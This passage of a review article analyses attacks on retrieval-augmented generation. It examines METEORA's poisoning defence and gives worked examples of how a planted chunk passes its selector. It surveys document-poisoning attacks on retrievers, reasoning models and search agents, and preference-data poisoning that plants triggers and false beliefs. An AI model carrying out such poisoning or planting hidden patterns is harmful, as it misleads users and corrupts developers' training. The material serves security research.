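| ContractNLI | 3 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| PrivacyQA | 6 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| QASPER | 8 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| FinQA | 10 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| CUAD | 12 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| MAUD | 33 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Average | – | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

(The average in the re-ranker column belongs to the best single re-ranker, while the figures above it come from whichever did best on each dataset.)

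METEORA's average recall is 11 points higher than the best re-ranker's. Without DPO the lead is still 6 points, so the untuned rationales and the selector account for slightly more of it than the tuning does. DPO improved recall on every dataset, by 3 to 7 points, which is a reasonable sign that what the generator learned with the evidence available carries over to generating rationales without it.

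The largest gain from DPO was on MAUD, where the score in the table rose from 0.65 to 0.72. That is 7 points, or about 11% of the starting value. The paper's text puts the gain at 23.7%, which matches neither figure and may come from another chunk size or an earlier run. The table is the safer source. If the researchers tested on all 1,676 MAUD questions, a 7-point gain is far more than chance would usually produce. If they used only a held-out tenth, about 168 questions, the gain could be luck, and the agreement across all six datasets would be better evidence that DPO helps.

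Several questions also often concern the same document. PrivacyQA's 194 questions, for example, cover only seven privacy policies. If the researchers split the data by question rather than by document, the generator could have been trained on evidence from the same policy it was tested on. The table has no results for a generator trained in one field and tested in another, so it cannot confirm the researchers' explanation that search behaviour learned on scientific papers transfers to law.

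METEORA was most useful on long documents. The average merger agreement would fill nearly 690 chunks of 512 tokens, and METEORA selected 33 of them, about 5%. Recall fell with smaller chunks, but METEORA still beat the re-rankers. With 256-token chunks, it found 58% of the evidence in MAUD, compared with 37% for the best re-ranker shown. With 128-token chunks, the figures were 39% and 15%. Re-rankers did better on FinQA, where documents average about 700 tokens. Saxena and colleagues attribute this to FinQA being built from passages that already contain the answer.

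The headline figures need some unpacking. The project page reports 13.41% higher recall and 21.05% higher precision than the competition, but these describe two different versions of the system:

| System | Average recall | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Best re-ranker on each measure | 0.82 | 0.19 |
| METEORA with neighbouring chunks | 0.93 | 0.19 |
| METEORA without neighbouring chunks | 0.89 | 0.23 |

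Adding neighbours raises recall by 4 points but removes the precision advantage over the best re-ranker. Both versions at least match that re-ranker on each measure, so a user has to choose between higher recall and higher precision. Precision is low in either case. On MAUD it was 0.03 with neighbours, so about one chunk in 33 contained marked evidence, and the answering model had to find it among the rest.

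The claim that METEORA needs 80% less evidence is weaker. It comes from the number of chunks each re-ranker needed to reach a comparable recall, which for the conventional re-rankers averaged about five times METEORA's number. Most of that average comes from ContractNLI, where METEORA reached a recall of 1.00 with three chunks. The conventional re-rankers' figure there is 21.33 times as many, or 64 chunks, the largest number the researchers tested. On the other five datasets, the conventional re-rankers needed 0.8 to 2.4 times as many chunks as METEORA, or about 1.7 to 1.8 times on average, so the saving was a little over 40%.

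Saxena and colleagues also report a 33.34% improvement in answer accuracy, with GPT-4o marking each answer right or wrong. This is probably a relative gain, like their figures for recall. In a human evaluation, participants rated their confidence at 3.64 out of 5 and agreed with the ground truth 86% of the time. The researchers say this confirms that the rationales make the system interpretable. But interpretability is separate from resistance to attack, since a reader may understand why METEORA picked a chunk that is false.

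### The poisoning test

To test that resistance, the researchers poisoned 30% of the question-and-answer instances. Three language models wrote the false text: Law-Chat for the legal datasets, Finma-7b-full for finance and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for academic papers. Each model received a question and the correct context, and had to write a plausible wrong answer and a passage of about 100 words that might mislead a model into choosing it. The researchers then inserted the passage into the document that contained the correct evidence.

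Most of the passage in the Fiverr example sounds like any other privacy policy. The false claim comes at the end, after reassuring remarks about encryption and the company's promise not to sell user content.

The comparison was with a perplexity filter. Perplexity measures how surprising a language model finds a text, and the filter flags text that looks unusual. Fluent passages written by language models are rarely surprising, so the filter was always likely to struggle. The researchers scored both defences with F1, which here combines the precision and recall of detecting poisoned chunks:

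F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

| Dataset | Perplexity filter, F1 | METEORA, F1 | Poisoned chunks METEORA flagged, % | Flagged as instruction violations, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContractNLI | 0.08 | 0.51 | 44.0 | 42.6 |
| PrivacyQA | 0.15 | 0.48 | 49.0 | 43.2 |
| QASPER | 0.11 | 0.44 | 42.0 | 32.1 |
| FinQA | 0.11 | 0.43 | 39.0 | 37.0 |
| MAUD | 0.06 | 0.39 | 46.1 | 46.1 |
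| CUAD | 0.09 | 0.33 | 26.0 | 24.6 |

METEORA beat the filter by a wide margin on every dataset, and the project page describes the result as a 4.4-fold improvement. In absolute terms the defence is still weak, because it flagged only 41% of poisoned chunks on average. An earlier version of the paper, from June 2025, gave an average recall of 0.47, also under half. On the commercial contracts in CUAD, the setting closest to the liability example, METEORA flagged about 25% of poisoned chunks, and smaller chunks did not improve that.

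The verifier may also discard a lot of genuine text. If the share of poisoned chunks flagged is the recall used in the F1 scores, the F1 formula gives a precision of between 0.34 and 0.61. The verifier would then have removed roughly one genuine chunk for every poisoned one. Saxena and colleagues write that the verifier's interpretable behaviour prevents cascades of false positives, but these figures suggest that false positives were common.

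They also write that the system "fails completely" without a defence, because its F1 score is zero. This score measures detection, so a system that flags nothing scores zero whatever answers it gives. METEORA's scores also measure detection, so they do not support the researchers' suggestion that it answered the poisoned questions correctly. The answering model might answer correctly by ignoring a false chunk that passed the verifier, or answer wrongly because the verifier had removed the true one.

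### What the verifier was detecting

Nearly all the flags were for instruction violations. The researchers conclude that attackers mainly try to change how the model works rather than the facts it receives. But the prompt that produced these passages asks for false answers and misleading text, and the Fiverr passage contains no commands.

A better explanation comes from the verifier's prompt, which presents the rationales as flagging instructions, so an instruction violation would mean that a chunk does not fit what the rationales say to look for. If so, the verifier caught false passages mostly because they did not fit the rationales, rather than because it recognised them as false. A passage written to fit the rationales should be harder to catch.

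The other flags support this reading. On MAUD, the verifier flagged no poisoned chunks for factual errors or contradictions, although all of them were meant to be false. On each of the six datasets, it flagged at most 1.8% of poisoned chunks for contradictions. A language model is unlikely to have memorised a particular merger agreement, so it can seldom identify a false clause as a factual error. Contradictions should be easier to find, because the true evidence was in the same document and METEORA usually selects it. The verifier may miss them because it uses summaries of earlier chunks. A summary saying that a chunk "discusses" liability omits the detail that a false clause would contradict.

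The attacker in this test also had no knowledge of the defence. The models that wrote the passages received the question and the correct context, but not the rationales, the selector's encoder or the verifier's prompt, and they did not revise passages that failed. The results therefore show how METEORA handles fluent false text from an attacker who does not know how the system screens passages. An adaptive attacker would know this, so the scores above should be treated as an upper estimate of how well METEORA would do against one.

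### Does the tuning itself help?

Saxena and colleagues argue that DPO makes rationale generation more robust to poisoned content for three main reasons. The first is that DPO needs no separate reward model. They regard reinforcement learning with such a model as opaque and vulnerable to data poisoning. That vulnerability concerns corrupted training data, whereas their experiment planted false text in documents. DPO also still trains on preference pairs, which an attacker can corrupt.

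The paper's second reason is that rationales make the path to the evidence explicit, which is an advantage over a similarity score. But rationales from an untuned generator are just as readable, so this is a reason to use rationales, not to train the generator with DPO.

The third reason is the most convincing. DPO produces rationales that are more precise and better suited to the field, and both the selector and the verifier depend on them. A precise rationale should help the selector find the true clause more often, as the results on clean documents show, and give the verifier a narrower description of what belongs. The same precision could help an attacker who knows or can guess the rationale, because it shows more exactly what to imitate.

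The training data offer no direct support for any of these arguments. The rejected rationales were natural mistakes, such as looking in the wrong section, not responses to planted text. DPO therefore taught the generator to avoid searches that fail in documents without planted text, but the generator had no examples from which to learn which searches such text can easily mislead. A rationale that always leads to the true clause in training could also lead to every imitation of it.

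The poisoning results compare the full METEORA system only with the perplexity filter and with no defence. Running METEORA without DPO on the same poisoned documents would show how much of the improvement in F1, if any, comes from the tuning. This would be a small experiment, because the researchers already had the untuned version and used it on the clean documents.

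## How crafted documents exploit predictable rationales

A crafted document can exploit a rationale generator in two ways, depending on what the generator reads. METEORA's generator reads only the question, so no document can change its rationales, but an attacker who can guess the rationales can write text that matches them. In other systems, the model reads retrieved documents before it reasons, so a document can redirect the reasoning itself.

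Nobody seems to have published an attack of either kind on a DPO-tuned rationale generator. The closest evidence comes from attacks on ordinary retrieval systems, reasoning models and search agents.

### Guessing what the system will search for

Writing text to fit a rationale works only if the attacker can roughly predict the rationale, can add text to the collection, and faces a selector that favours text resembling the rationale. METEORA's selector does favour such text, because it compares embeddings and leaves questions of truth to the verifier. A company that drafts the contract can easily add text. The training matters most for whether the attacker can predict the rationale.

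An attacker would have access to METEORA's starting model, which is open, and to the prompt and code that Saxena and colleagues have published. The questions are also fairly easy to guess, since people reviewing contracts tend to ask about the same things, such as liability, termination and governing law. The attacker could run the untuned model on these questions and use its rationales as a first guess at the tuned model's. Nobody has measured how good this guess would be. It would not have to match word for word, because the embedding of a passage about limits on liability would be fairly close to that of any sensible rationale on that subject.

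Saxena and colleagues argue that DPO gives some protection because false text is less likely to match a specific rationale by coincidence. But an attacker who has guessed the rationale does not depend on coincidence, and may benefit from the rationale's extra detail.

DPO could therefore help either side. METEORA reserves a place for the chunk that best matches each rationale *r*, and a planted chunk *p* takes that place if

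cos(*r*, *p*) > cos(*r*, *e*) for every genuine chunk *e*

If DPO brings the rationale closer to the true clause, the right-hand side rises for that clause and the planted chunk must score higher to be selected. If DPO also makes rationales more alike across liability questions, the attacker can write a better *p*. DPO raised METEORA's recall, which is some evidence for the first effect, but there is no evidence on the second. Researchers could compare the two effects by testing the tuned and untuned generators with the same planted chunks and counting how often the selector picks them.

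### What one planted chunk does to the selection

The earlier example of METEORA's cutoff had six chunks, whose similarities to the pooled rationales were 0.82, 0.80, 0.79, 0.61, 0.60 and 0.58. The selector kept three, because the list drops sharply after the third. Suppose an attacker now adds a chunk that scores 0.81. The drops become

0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.18, 0.01, 0.02

The drops have a mean of 0.04 and a standard deviation of about 0.063, so the large drop has a z-score of (0.18 − 0.04) / 0.063, or about 2.2. It now comes after the fourth chunk, so the selector keeps four chunks, including the planted one.

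A system that always keeps three chunks would also have let the planted chunk in, but it would have discarded the genuine chunk at 0.79. METEORA keeps that chunk, so if it contains the true clause, the answering model will receive both versions. But the planted chunk can get in without outscoring any genuine chunk, as long as it scores about as well as the weakest chunk above the gap.

A better match can do more damage, especially in a long document. Suppose the planted chunk scores 0.87 and the selector treats any drop with a z-score above 1.5 as large. In the short document, the drop from 0.87 to 0.82 is unremarkable. But suppose the contract has another 104 chunks, whose similarities fall evenly from 0.58 to 0.20. Most drops are then tiny, which brings the mean drop to 0.006 and the standard deviation to 0.017. The same drop from 0.87 to 0.82 now has a z-score of about 2.5, so the selector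 stops there.

| Planted chunk | Genuine chunks in the document | Kept from the pooled list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0.82, 0.80, 0.79 |
| 0.81 | 6 | 0.82, **0.81**, 0.80, 0.79 |
| 0.87 | 6 | **0.87**, 0.82, 0.80, 0.79 |
| 0.87 | 110 | **0.87** |

(Bold marks the planted chunk.) The true clause could still be included if it is the best match for a single rationale, whatever the cutoff, or if it sits next to a selected chunk, even if it matches no rationale. An attacker can get a planted chunk included in the same two ways.

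Hitting a particular score would be harder in practice than in this example. A 100-word passage, the length used in METEORA's poisoning test, would fill only about a quarter of a 512-token chunk, and the surrounding text would dilute its effect on the chunk's embedding. A company that drafts the whole contract could avoid this by writing whole chunks. Once selected, the planted chunk must still pass the verifier and change the answer. Suppose the chances of selection, passing the verifier and changing the answer were 90%, 74% and 60%, each given success at the step before. The attack would then succeed about 40% of the time. Only the 74% was measured. It is the share of poisoned chunks in CUAD that METEORA's verifier failed to flag, and a passage written to fit the rationales would probably pass more often.

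### Attacks on similarity search

Most published attacks on retrieval target the user's question, since most systems search with it. The best known is PoisonedRAG (2024). Zou and colleagues took target questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and added five passages for each to a collection of about 2.7 million texts. The system then gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the target questions, although the attack required no access to the retriever or the answering model. None of the five attacks they compared it with reached 70%.

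PoisonedRAG's passages are easy to filter out because they contain the target question. *CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) leaves the question out. It combines false text with harmless text on the same subject, then changes words in the harmless part so that the passages for one question would not cluster in embedding space. Jung, Zheng and colleagues planted ten passages per question and tested 1,000 questions from each of three datasets against seven defences. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, with Llama-3.1-8B as the answering model. HotpotQA questions require facts from several articles, and MS-MARCO contains Bing search queries.

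| Dataset | PoisonedRAG against a filter for the question's wording | CamoDocs against the same filter | PoisonedRAG, average over all defences | CamoDocs, average over all defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 7.6 | 75.2 | 43.9 | 60.8 |
| NQ | 7.1 | 40.4 | 41.9 | 31.6 |
| MS-MARCO | 11.8 | 27.7 | 42.9 | 24.7 |

CamoDocs evades the filter on every dataset, but its average success rate is higher than PoisonedRAG's only on HotpotQA. When Jung and colleagues put the question back into their passages, the average rose to 43% on NQ and 47% on MS-MARCO, so omitting the question had probably made the passages harder to retrieve. The attack also worked on newer commercial models. On HotpotQA, it succeeded on average 62% of the time against GPT-5.4-mini and 55% against Claude Haiku 4.5.

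These results suggest that text on the right subject is sometimes enough to fool a selector that searches with rationales, and that a close guess at the search text can help a lot. They also suggest a practical limit, because the altered words make the passages read oddly. Average perplexity is about 400 even after a step meant to keep the passages readable. A lawyer would notice such a passage in a contract, though an automated system might not.

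An attacker who wants to hide a true clause, rather than add a false one, may not need to guess the search text at all. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Someone Hid It!*, added ten tokens to each document that answered a question. They did this without using the question, the retriever or the rest of the collection. Their method looks for the edited document *d*′ that solves

minimise over *d*′ [the maximum over likely queries *q* of similarity(*d*′, *q*)]

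The attacker uses a small open model in place of the unknown retriever and a language model to generate likely queries. The attacker is therefore using the kind of worst-case objective that the DPO loss lacks.

Li and colleagues tested seven retrievers on questions about economics, psychology, biology and robotics. The average share of correct documents among the top 50 results fell most for Qwen1.5-7B, from 0.442 to 0.375. It fell by 0.01 to 0.04 for five other retrievers and hardly at all for Qwen3-Embedding, from 0.333 to 0.329. These effects are small, but the attacker had very little information, and two competing methods that were given the real question generally did less damage. When a language model wrote text to hide the correct documents, using a version of PoisonedRAG, the text made them easier to find.

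The added tokens push a document away from its whole subject, so they should also push it away from rationales on that subject. Nobody has tested this on a system like METEORA, whose Sentence-BERT encoder was not among the seven retrievers.

Attackers can also use DPO to train their own models. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) describes a generator that rewrites false documents. Its preference pairs favour versions that keep the false content and are close to the query but share little of its wording. The same training could presumably use a rationale in place of the query, and a predictable rationale would be a more stable target.

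The attacks in these experiments exploit encoders that match texts by similarity. The search text came from datasets rather than from a tuned generator, so preference tuning did not cause any of the retrieval failures. The experiments show that attackers can make documents resemble a search, but not whether DPO makes the search easier to predict.

### Documents that imitate reasoning

A crafted document can redirect a model's reasoning only if the model reads it. METEORA's verifier and answering model read the documents, but its rationale generator does not. Some other systems base the rationale on the documents. InstructRAG, for example, has the model write a rationale about the retrieved passages before it answers.

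*Divide and Doubt* (2026) includes InstructRAG among nine RAG configurations, each tested with three answering models on 100 NQ questions. Its attack, which spreads the deception over several varied documents, succeeded on average 61% of the time without access to the retriever and 66% with access, compared with 54% and 52% for PoisonedRAG. Against InstructRAG, it beat PoisonedRAG in all six comparisons. Asking a model to explain its sources therefore did not remove the advantage of a better-designed attack, although these averages do not separate the rationale's effect from that of the rest of the system.

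In *AdversarialCoT*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) planted only one document per question and aimed it at the model's visible reasoning. They first observed how the target model usually begins, moves between pieces of evidence and reaches a conclusion. A second model, Kimi-K2, then wrote a document that argues for a false answer in a similar way. Kimi-K2 could revise the document up to three times, after seeing whether the system had retrieved it and how the target model had responded to it.

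The researchers tested 100 questions from each of three datasets. After revision, the attack succeeded against Qwen3 on 71% of the questions from MS-MARCO, 74% from NQ and 80% from HotpotQA. For GLM-4.5, the figures were 59%, 52% and 71%. Without revision, its success rate ranged from 34 to 47% against Qwen3 and from 21 to 39% against GLM-4.5.

They compared the attack with earlier ones on two smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a Qwen model of the same size trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The table gives percentages. Overall success is the share of documents retrieved multiplied by the share of retrieved documents that misled the model.

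| Model | Attack | Retrieved | Misled the model once retrieved | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | PoisonedRAG | 99 | 58.6 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AdversarialCoT, unrevised | 74 | 71.6 | 53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AdversarialCoT, revised | 91 | 79.1 | 72 |
| Qwen-7B, R1-distilled | PoisonedRAG | 99 | 51.5 | 51 |
| Qwen-7B, R1-distilled | AdversarialCoT, unrevised | 74 | 75.7 | 56 |
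| Qwen-7B, R1-distilled | AdversarialCoT, revised | 91 | 81.3 | 74 |

The paper's reported improvement of up to 23 points is the gap between 74% and 51% on the distilled model. This gap combines the effects of imitating the model's reasoning and of revision, and the earlier attacks did not use revision. Without revision, AdversarialCoT scored 5 points above PoisonedRAG on one model and 5 points below it on the other, and with 100 questions such differences could easily be due to chance.

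The success rates after retrieval give imitation more support. Once retrieved, the unrevised documents misled the two models 72% and 76% of the time, against 59% and 52% for PoisonedRAG. Even this comparison is a little unfair, because the system retrieved the unrevised documents for only 74 of the 100 questions, and those may have been easier to attack.

Song and colleagues did not show that preference tuning makes a model vulnerable to crafted documents. The revised documents succeeded about equally often against the ordinary instruction-tuned model and the distilled reasoning model, and any capable reader can fall for a persuasive argument. Documents refined against one model usually worked less well on others, which suggests they exploited something particular to each model, but this could reflect differences in knowledge as much as in reasoning style. A cleaner test would keep the false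 argument the same and change only whether its organisation matches the target model's.

### Leading a search agent astray

A search agent reads the results of one search before it writes the next query. Each new query works much like a search rationale, except that the documents the agent has already read can influence it. An attacker can therefore use those documents to change what the system looks for, which is impossible with METEORA's generator.

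In *KidnapRAG*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) attacked search agents with a chain of documents. Some match the agent's early searches and direct it towards an invented subject. Linking documents keep it on that subject, and a final document supplies the attacker's answer. Because nobody else has written about the invented subject, the attacker's documents have no competition once the agent searches for it.

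The experiments used ReAct, an agent framework that alternates reasoning with searches, and WebThinker, a framework designed for reasoning models. The table gives the percentage of HotpotQA questions for which the agent gave the attacker's answer. The first column of results shows the most successful of five earlier attacks for each agent.

| Agent | Best earlier attack | KidnapRAG without linking documents | KidnapRAG with the best number of links |
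|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, Qwen2.5-32B | 30 | 28 | 39 |
| ReAct, Llama-3.3-70B | 16 | 51 | 64 |
| WebThinker, QwQ-32B | 4 | 19 | 51 |
| WebThinker, DeepSeek-R1-32B | 9 | 3 | 23 |

The last column contains the paper's main results. They make the attack look somewhat better than it would be in practice, because the researchers tried several chain lengths and reported the best for each agent, while an attacker would have to find that length. With no linking documents, KidnapRAG did worse than an earlier attack on two of the four agents. But the full chain has a large advantage on three of the four, and it also beat the earlier attacks on two other datasets, with success rates between 39% and 78%.

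Two further tests support the explanation that the sequence matters. When Choi and colleagues merged the chain into a single document, the attack's success rate on HotpotQA fell from 39% to 12% for the Qwen agent and from 51% to 6% for QwQ. When they removed the final document, the Qwen agent never gave the attacker's answer, but the remaining documents still redirected its search enough to lower its accuracy from 68% to 24%.

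In the main experiments, the researchers assumed that the attacker could see the agent's reasoning and search queries. When they hid these for the WebThinker agents, the attack success rate on HotpotQA fell from 51% to 38% for QwQ and stayed at 23% for DeepSeek-R1. On the other two datasets, it fell by 10 to 27 points. Seeing the reasoning and queries therefore helps the attacker but is not essential, perhaps because the attacker can often guess an agent's first searches from the question.

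Unlike the poisoning in METEORA's test, KidnapRAG ends with a document that explicitly instructs the agent to give a particular answer, so its success rate partly measures whether the agent obeys instructions in documents. Preference tuning might affect that obedience, but the study has no untuned models for comparison. The ReAct and WebThinker agents also used different models, so we cannot tell how much the models' training explains the differences between the two types of agent.

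An attacker who only wants to stop a search agent from finding the truth has an easier task. In *The Web Doesn't Sit Still*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that revises its strategies over three rounds, while the agent receives a description of the strategies from earlier rounds. Without an attack, DeepSeek-V3.2 answered 88% of the HotpotQA questions correctly. Under attack, it answered 9 to 21% correctly, depending on the round and conditions, but it adopted the attacker's answer only 6 to 24% of the time. An earlier attack, AuthChain, got it to adopt a false answer in up to 55% of cases but left its accuracy at 37% or higher.

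Some agents were much more robust. GLM-5.1 answered 92% of questions correctly without an attack and 78 to 82% in five of the six attack conditions, but 30% in the other. Wang and colleagues did not test whether differences in preference tuning explain the variation between agents.

### Fluent answers without content

A useless answer may attract less attention than a false one. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called DEJA, designed to produce "soft failures", which are fluent responses that discuss the subject but commit to nothing. For each question, the attacker plants one document that gives reasons to doubt that the question has a settled answer. A language model repeatedly revises the document, guided by a score for how informative the system's response is.

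The researchers tested Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B on NQ, HotpotQA and FiQA, a set of questions about finance. They used only questions that the system had answered substantively without an attack. DEJA produced soft failures in 82 to 92% of cases on NQ, 94 to 98% on FiQA and 80 to 82% on HotpotQA. Refusals were rare on NQ and FiQA, and made up 4 to 14% of responses on HotpotQA.

DEJA's advantage over earlier attacks varied a lot. On HotpotQA with Llama-2-7B, it produced soft failures in 80% of cases, against 29% for the best of three earlier attacks adapted to the same goal. On FiQA with Mistral-7B, simple injected instructions already produced them in 89% of cases, which left little room for improvement. Repeated revision added a fairly small gain. On HotpotQA with Llama-2-7B, a document written in one attempt produced soft failures in 73% of cases, compared with 81% for the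 full method in the same test.

Soft failures are hard for users to diagnose because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, people will probably blame gaps in the collection rather than an attacker. METEORA's muddled answer to the liability question involved no attacker, yet it closely resembles the responses DEJA is designed to produce.

Zhang and colleagues attribute soft failures to safety alignment, the training that teaches models to avoid harmful or overconfident answers. Preference pairs that favour cautious answers could plausibly teach a model to hedge whenever its sources seem to conflict. But hedging is also a sensible response to conflicting sources, and their main experiments cannot separate the two explanations because they do not compare a model before and after alignment. In METEORA, any excessive caution in the answers would have to come from the general training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct,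 because the rationale pairs train only the rationale generator.

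## How poisoned preference data plants patterns

An attacker who can change a rationale generator's preference pairs can choose its habits, whereas one who can only write documents has to guess them. Suppose the attacker wants liability searches to favour a section headed "Commercial Adjustments", where few lawyers would put a liability cap. They add that heading to the chosen rationales in some of the training pairs. Once the developers have trained the generator on those pairs, it looks for that heading, and the attacker can put a false clause under it in any contract they draft.

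### Why a few consistent pairs can matter

Each pair pushes the model's parameters towards its chosen rationale and away from its rejected one. This attacker only wants to make "Commercial Adjustments" more likely. Honest pairs about other things slightly raise or lower that likelihood, while the poisoned pairs all raise it.

Suppose a training set has 1,800 honest pairs and 200 poisoned ones, every push has size 1, and the honest pushes go either way at random. The poisoned pushes add up to 200. The honest ones mostly cancel, typically leaving a total of about √1,800, or 42, in either direction. Adding more honest pairs of this kind helps little, because each poisoned pair still gives its full push in every pass through the data.

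Honest pairs that make the same comparison as the poisoned ones do help. If a share *q* of the labels for one comparison are wrong, the average loss for that comparison is

−(1 − *q*) · log σ(*m*) − *q* · log σ(−*m*)

where *m* is the margin in favour of the honest choice. The loss is lowest when σ(*m*) = 1 − *q*. With 10% wrong labels, the model still gives the honest choice a probability of 0.9, and the attacker would need more than half of the labels to reverse the preference. DPO's weighting also works against the attacker here, since honest pairs gain weight when the model starts to order them wrongly. Poisoning should therefore be easiest where the honest pairs have little to say, such as on an unusual heading or a rare type of question.

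### False facts from ordinary feedback

Early research compared DPO with reinforcement learning. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues asked in 2024 whether poisoning is a real threat to alignment, and answered in their paper's title, "maybe more so than you think". In principle, either method could be more vulnerable. DPO trains the generator directly on poisoned pairs, whereas in reinforcement learning from human feedback the pairs must first mislead a reward model. But a misled reward model can then reward the planted pattern in outputs the attacker never wrote. The newer experiments discussed here vary what the attacker controls and do not compare the two methods.

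Attacks on preference data typically required an attacker to control both the query and the response. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) assumed only an ordinary user who can write prompts and vote on the replies. In their simplest example, the attacker invents an animal called a wag. They ask the model to flip a coin and, depending on the result, state either that a wag lives in the African jungle or that no such species exists. They then upvote the first statement whenever it appears. The coin flip matters because an attacker can reinforce only what the model writes, and upvotes can't make a statement more likely if the model would already write it every time.

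Most of the experiments used Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method related to DPO that learns from single outputs marked good or bad. The researchers trained the open model Zephyr-7B-beta on 2,000 examples, 10% of which were poisoned. On questions with two options, the rate at which it picked the false statement rose from 5% to 51%. The rate rose to 65% when the attacker's prompts also contained the question "What is a wag?". Scores on a short test of general knowledge stayed about the same.

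Diluting the poisoned data with honest examples gave little protection. With false financial news, 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 honest ones led the model to pick the false option 73% of the time, compared with 34% for a model without poisoned data. Hillel and colleagues hypothesise that this is because the poisoned examples all push the model in the same direction, while the honest ones are mostly irrelevant to the target.

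The attack was much weaker when the model had to write an answer instead of choosing one. With up to 5,000 training examples, it described invented animals and financial news much as it had before. Even with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, only 16% of its answers contained the planted claim. Insecure code was the exception, as 60% of the model's programs switched off a check that protects internet connections after training on the standard 2,000 examples. Hillel and colleagues infer that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already write than to teach it a new fact. If so, search habits may be fairly easy to plant, because a generator can already recommend one section of a contract over another.

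The researchers then repeated the test on invented animals with DPO, again using 2,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned. Their figures for DPO are 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% in open answers. They describe these effects as comparable to KTO's, but KTO's figure on multiple-choice questions was far higher, at 51 to 65%. The results for open answers are closer because KTO had hardly changed those answers with this amount of data. The experiment shows that the attack can have some effect under DPO, but not that the two losses are equally vulnerable. The researchers also adjusted some training settings to keep DPO stable, which may account for part of the gap.

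*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) also found a limited effect. Its attack aimed to make a model speak negatively about AI whenever the subject came up. With 10% of the preference pairs poisoned, DPO produced this behaviour in 30% of tests with Pythia-2.8B and 7% with Qwen2.5-7B. The models seem to have learned the poisoned preference but only partly carried it over to what they wrote. This gap between ranking and writing, described earlier, helps the defender here. It also means an attacker cannot judge success by whether the tuned model ranks the poisoned outputs higher.

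### Correct labels and altered inputs

A developer who inspects the pairs may notice a chosen output that is plainly worse than the rejected one. *DPOison-VL* (Jian and Yang, 2026) avoids this by leaving every label and response correct and changing only the training images for vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. In one task, the attacker wants the model to identify Donald Trump as Joe Biden. Each poisoned pair contains a picture of Biden, a chosen response naming Biden and a rejected one naming Trump. The attacker changes the picture's pixel values by at most 8 on a scale of 255.

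The method engineers the consistent push described above. Let *M* be the margin by which the model prefers the right name for pictures of Trump, *g*ₜ the gradient of *M*, and *g*ₚ the gradient of the DPO loss on the poisoned pairs. A small training step of size η changes the margin by about

−η · (*g*ₜ · *g*ₚ)

from the poisoned pairs alone. The attacker therefore adjusts the pixels until the two gradients point in similar directions, then keeps the pairs with the strongest predicted effect. When the developer trains on them, the model learns from correctly labelled pictures of Biden to misname Trump.

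The table shows the percentage of new, unaltered pictures for which Qwen3-VL-2B gave the attacker's answer. The poisoned pairs amounted to 2% of the clean training set, or about 250 pairs, in the first and last tasks, and 5% in the second.

| Training data | Trump named as Biden | Red car called blue | Red traffic light called green |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alterations | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Random alterations to images | 2.5 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
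| DPOison-VL | 79.8 | 66.5 | 98.0 |
| Flipped labels, images unaltered | 83.8 | 64.0 | 98.5 |

Random changes did almost nothing, so the attack depends on calculated alterations, not just damage to the pictures. Flipping labels worked slightly better in two of the three tasks, so DPOison-VL's main advantage is that it is harder to notice. The tuned model still answered correctly for 86 to 98% of the pictures the attacker did not want it to get wrong, such as those of Biden.

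Jian and Yang assume that the attacker has the victim's starting weights, which is realistic for open models. To test whether the attack transfers, they trained three other models on the same altered images. The success rate fell to 41–59% for traffic lights and 12.5–20.5% for the other two tasks. Without the alterations, it was at most 0.5%, so the attack carries over, but much less reliably.

Text is harder to alter invisibly than images, because a reader could notice even a one-word change. The closest equivalent in METEORA would be altering the evidence passage, which its generator sees during training. An attacker might reword that passage without changing its meaning, leave both rationales and their label intact, and still influence what the generator learns. This is an inference from images to text, and the attack would probably be weaker because text allows fewer possible changes.

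### Correct answers and altered reasoning

The closest tested case to a poisoned rationale comes from supervised fine-tuning. In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) altered the reasoning in a public training set but kept its questions and correct final answers. They had a language model insert references to an invented textbook, *The Organic Chemist* by John Doe, into ten organic chemistry solutions in a set of 1,000. After training on the set, Qwen2.5-14B recommended the book in 79% of its answers to 100 new questions about how to study organic chemistry, but never in answers on other topics.

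A pattern planted in one subject could also appear in another. Solutions to chemistry problems that mentioned a particular VPN, a service that hides a user's internet traffic, led the model to recommend it in 69% of answers about online privacy. As in *LLM Hypnosis*, adding a recommendation was easier than overriding what the model had already learned. The researchers tried to teach the model the false idea that only benzene-like molecules are aromatic, and succeeded in 43% of answers. The false idea that VPNs provide complete anonymity, planted through chemistry, appeared in 22%.

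A check on final answers would pass all of these examples. Training on the poisoned set with the VPN references also raised accuracy on MATH-500, a mathematics test, from 78.0% to 88.2%, which would encourage a developer to adopt the data. The lower figure is for the model before any reasoning training, so the improvement presumably comes from the hundreds of good solutions and not from the poison.

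Chaudhari and colleagues then tested whether later DPO would remove the pattern. They used the mathematics pairs from Step-DPO and, to save computing time, a smaller model, Qwen-3B.

| Stage | Attack success, % | MATH-500, % |
|---|---|---|
| After poisoned fine-tuning | 60 | 63.8 |
| After one pass of DPO | 56 | 61.8 |
| After two passes of DPO | 51 | 51.2 |

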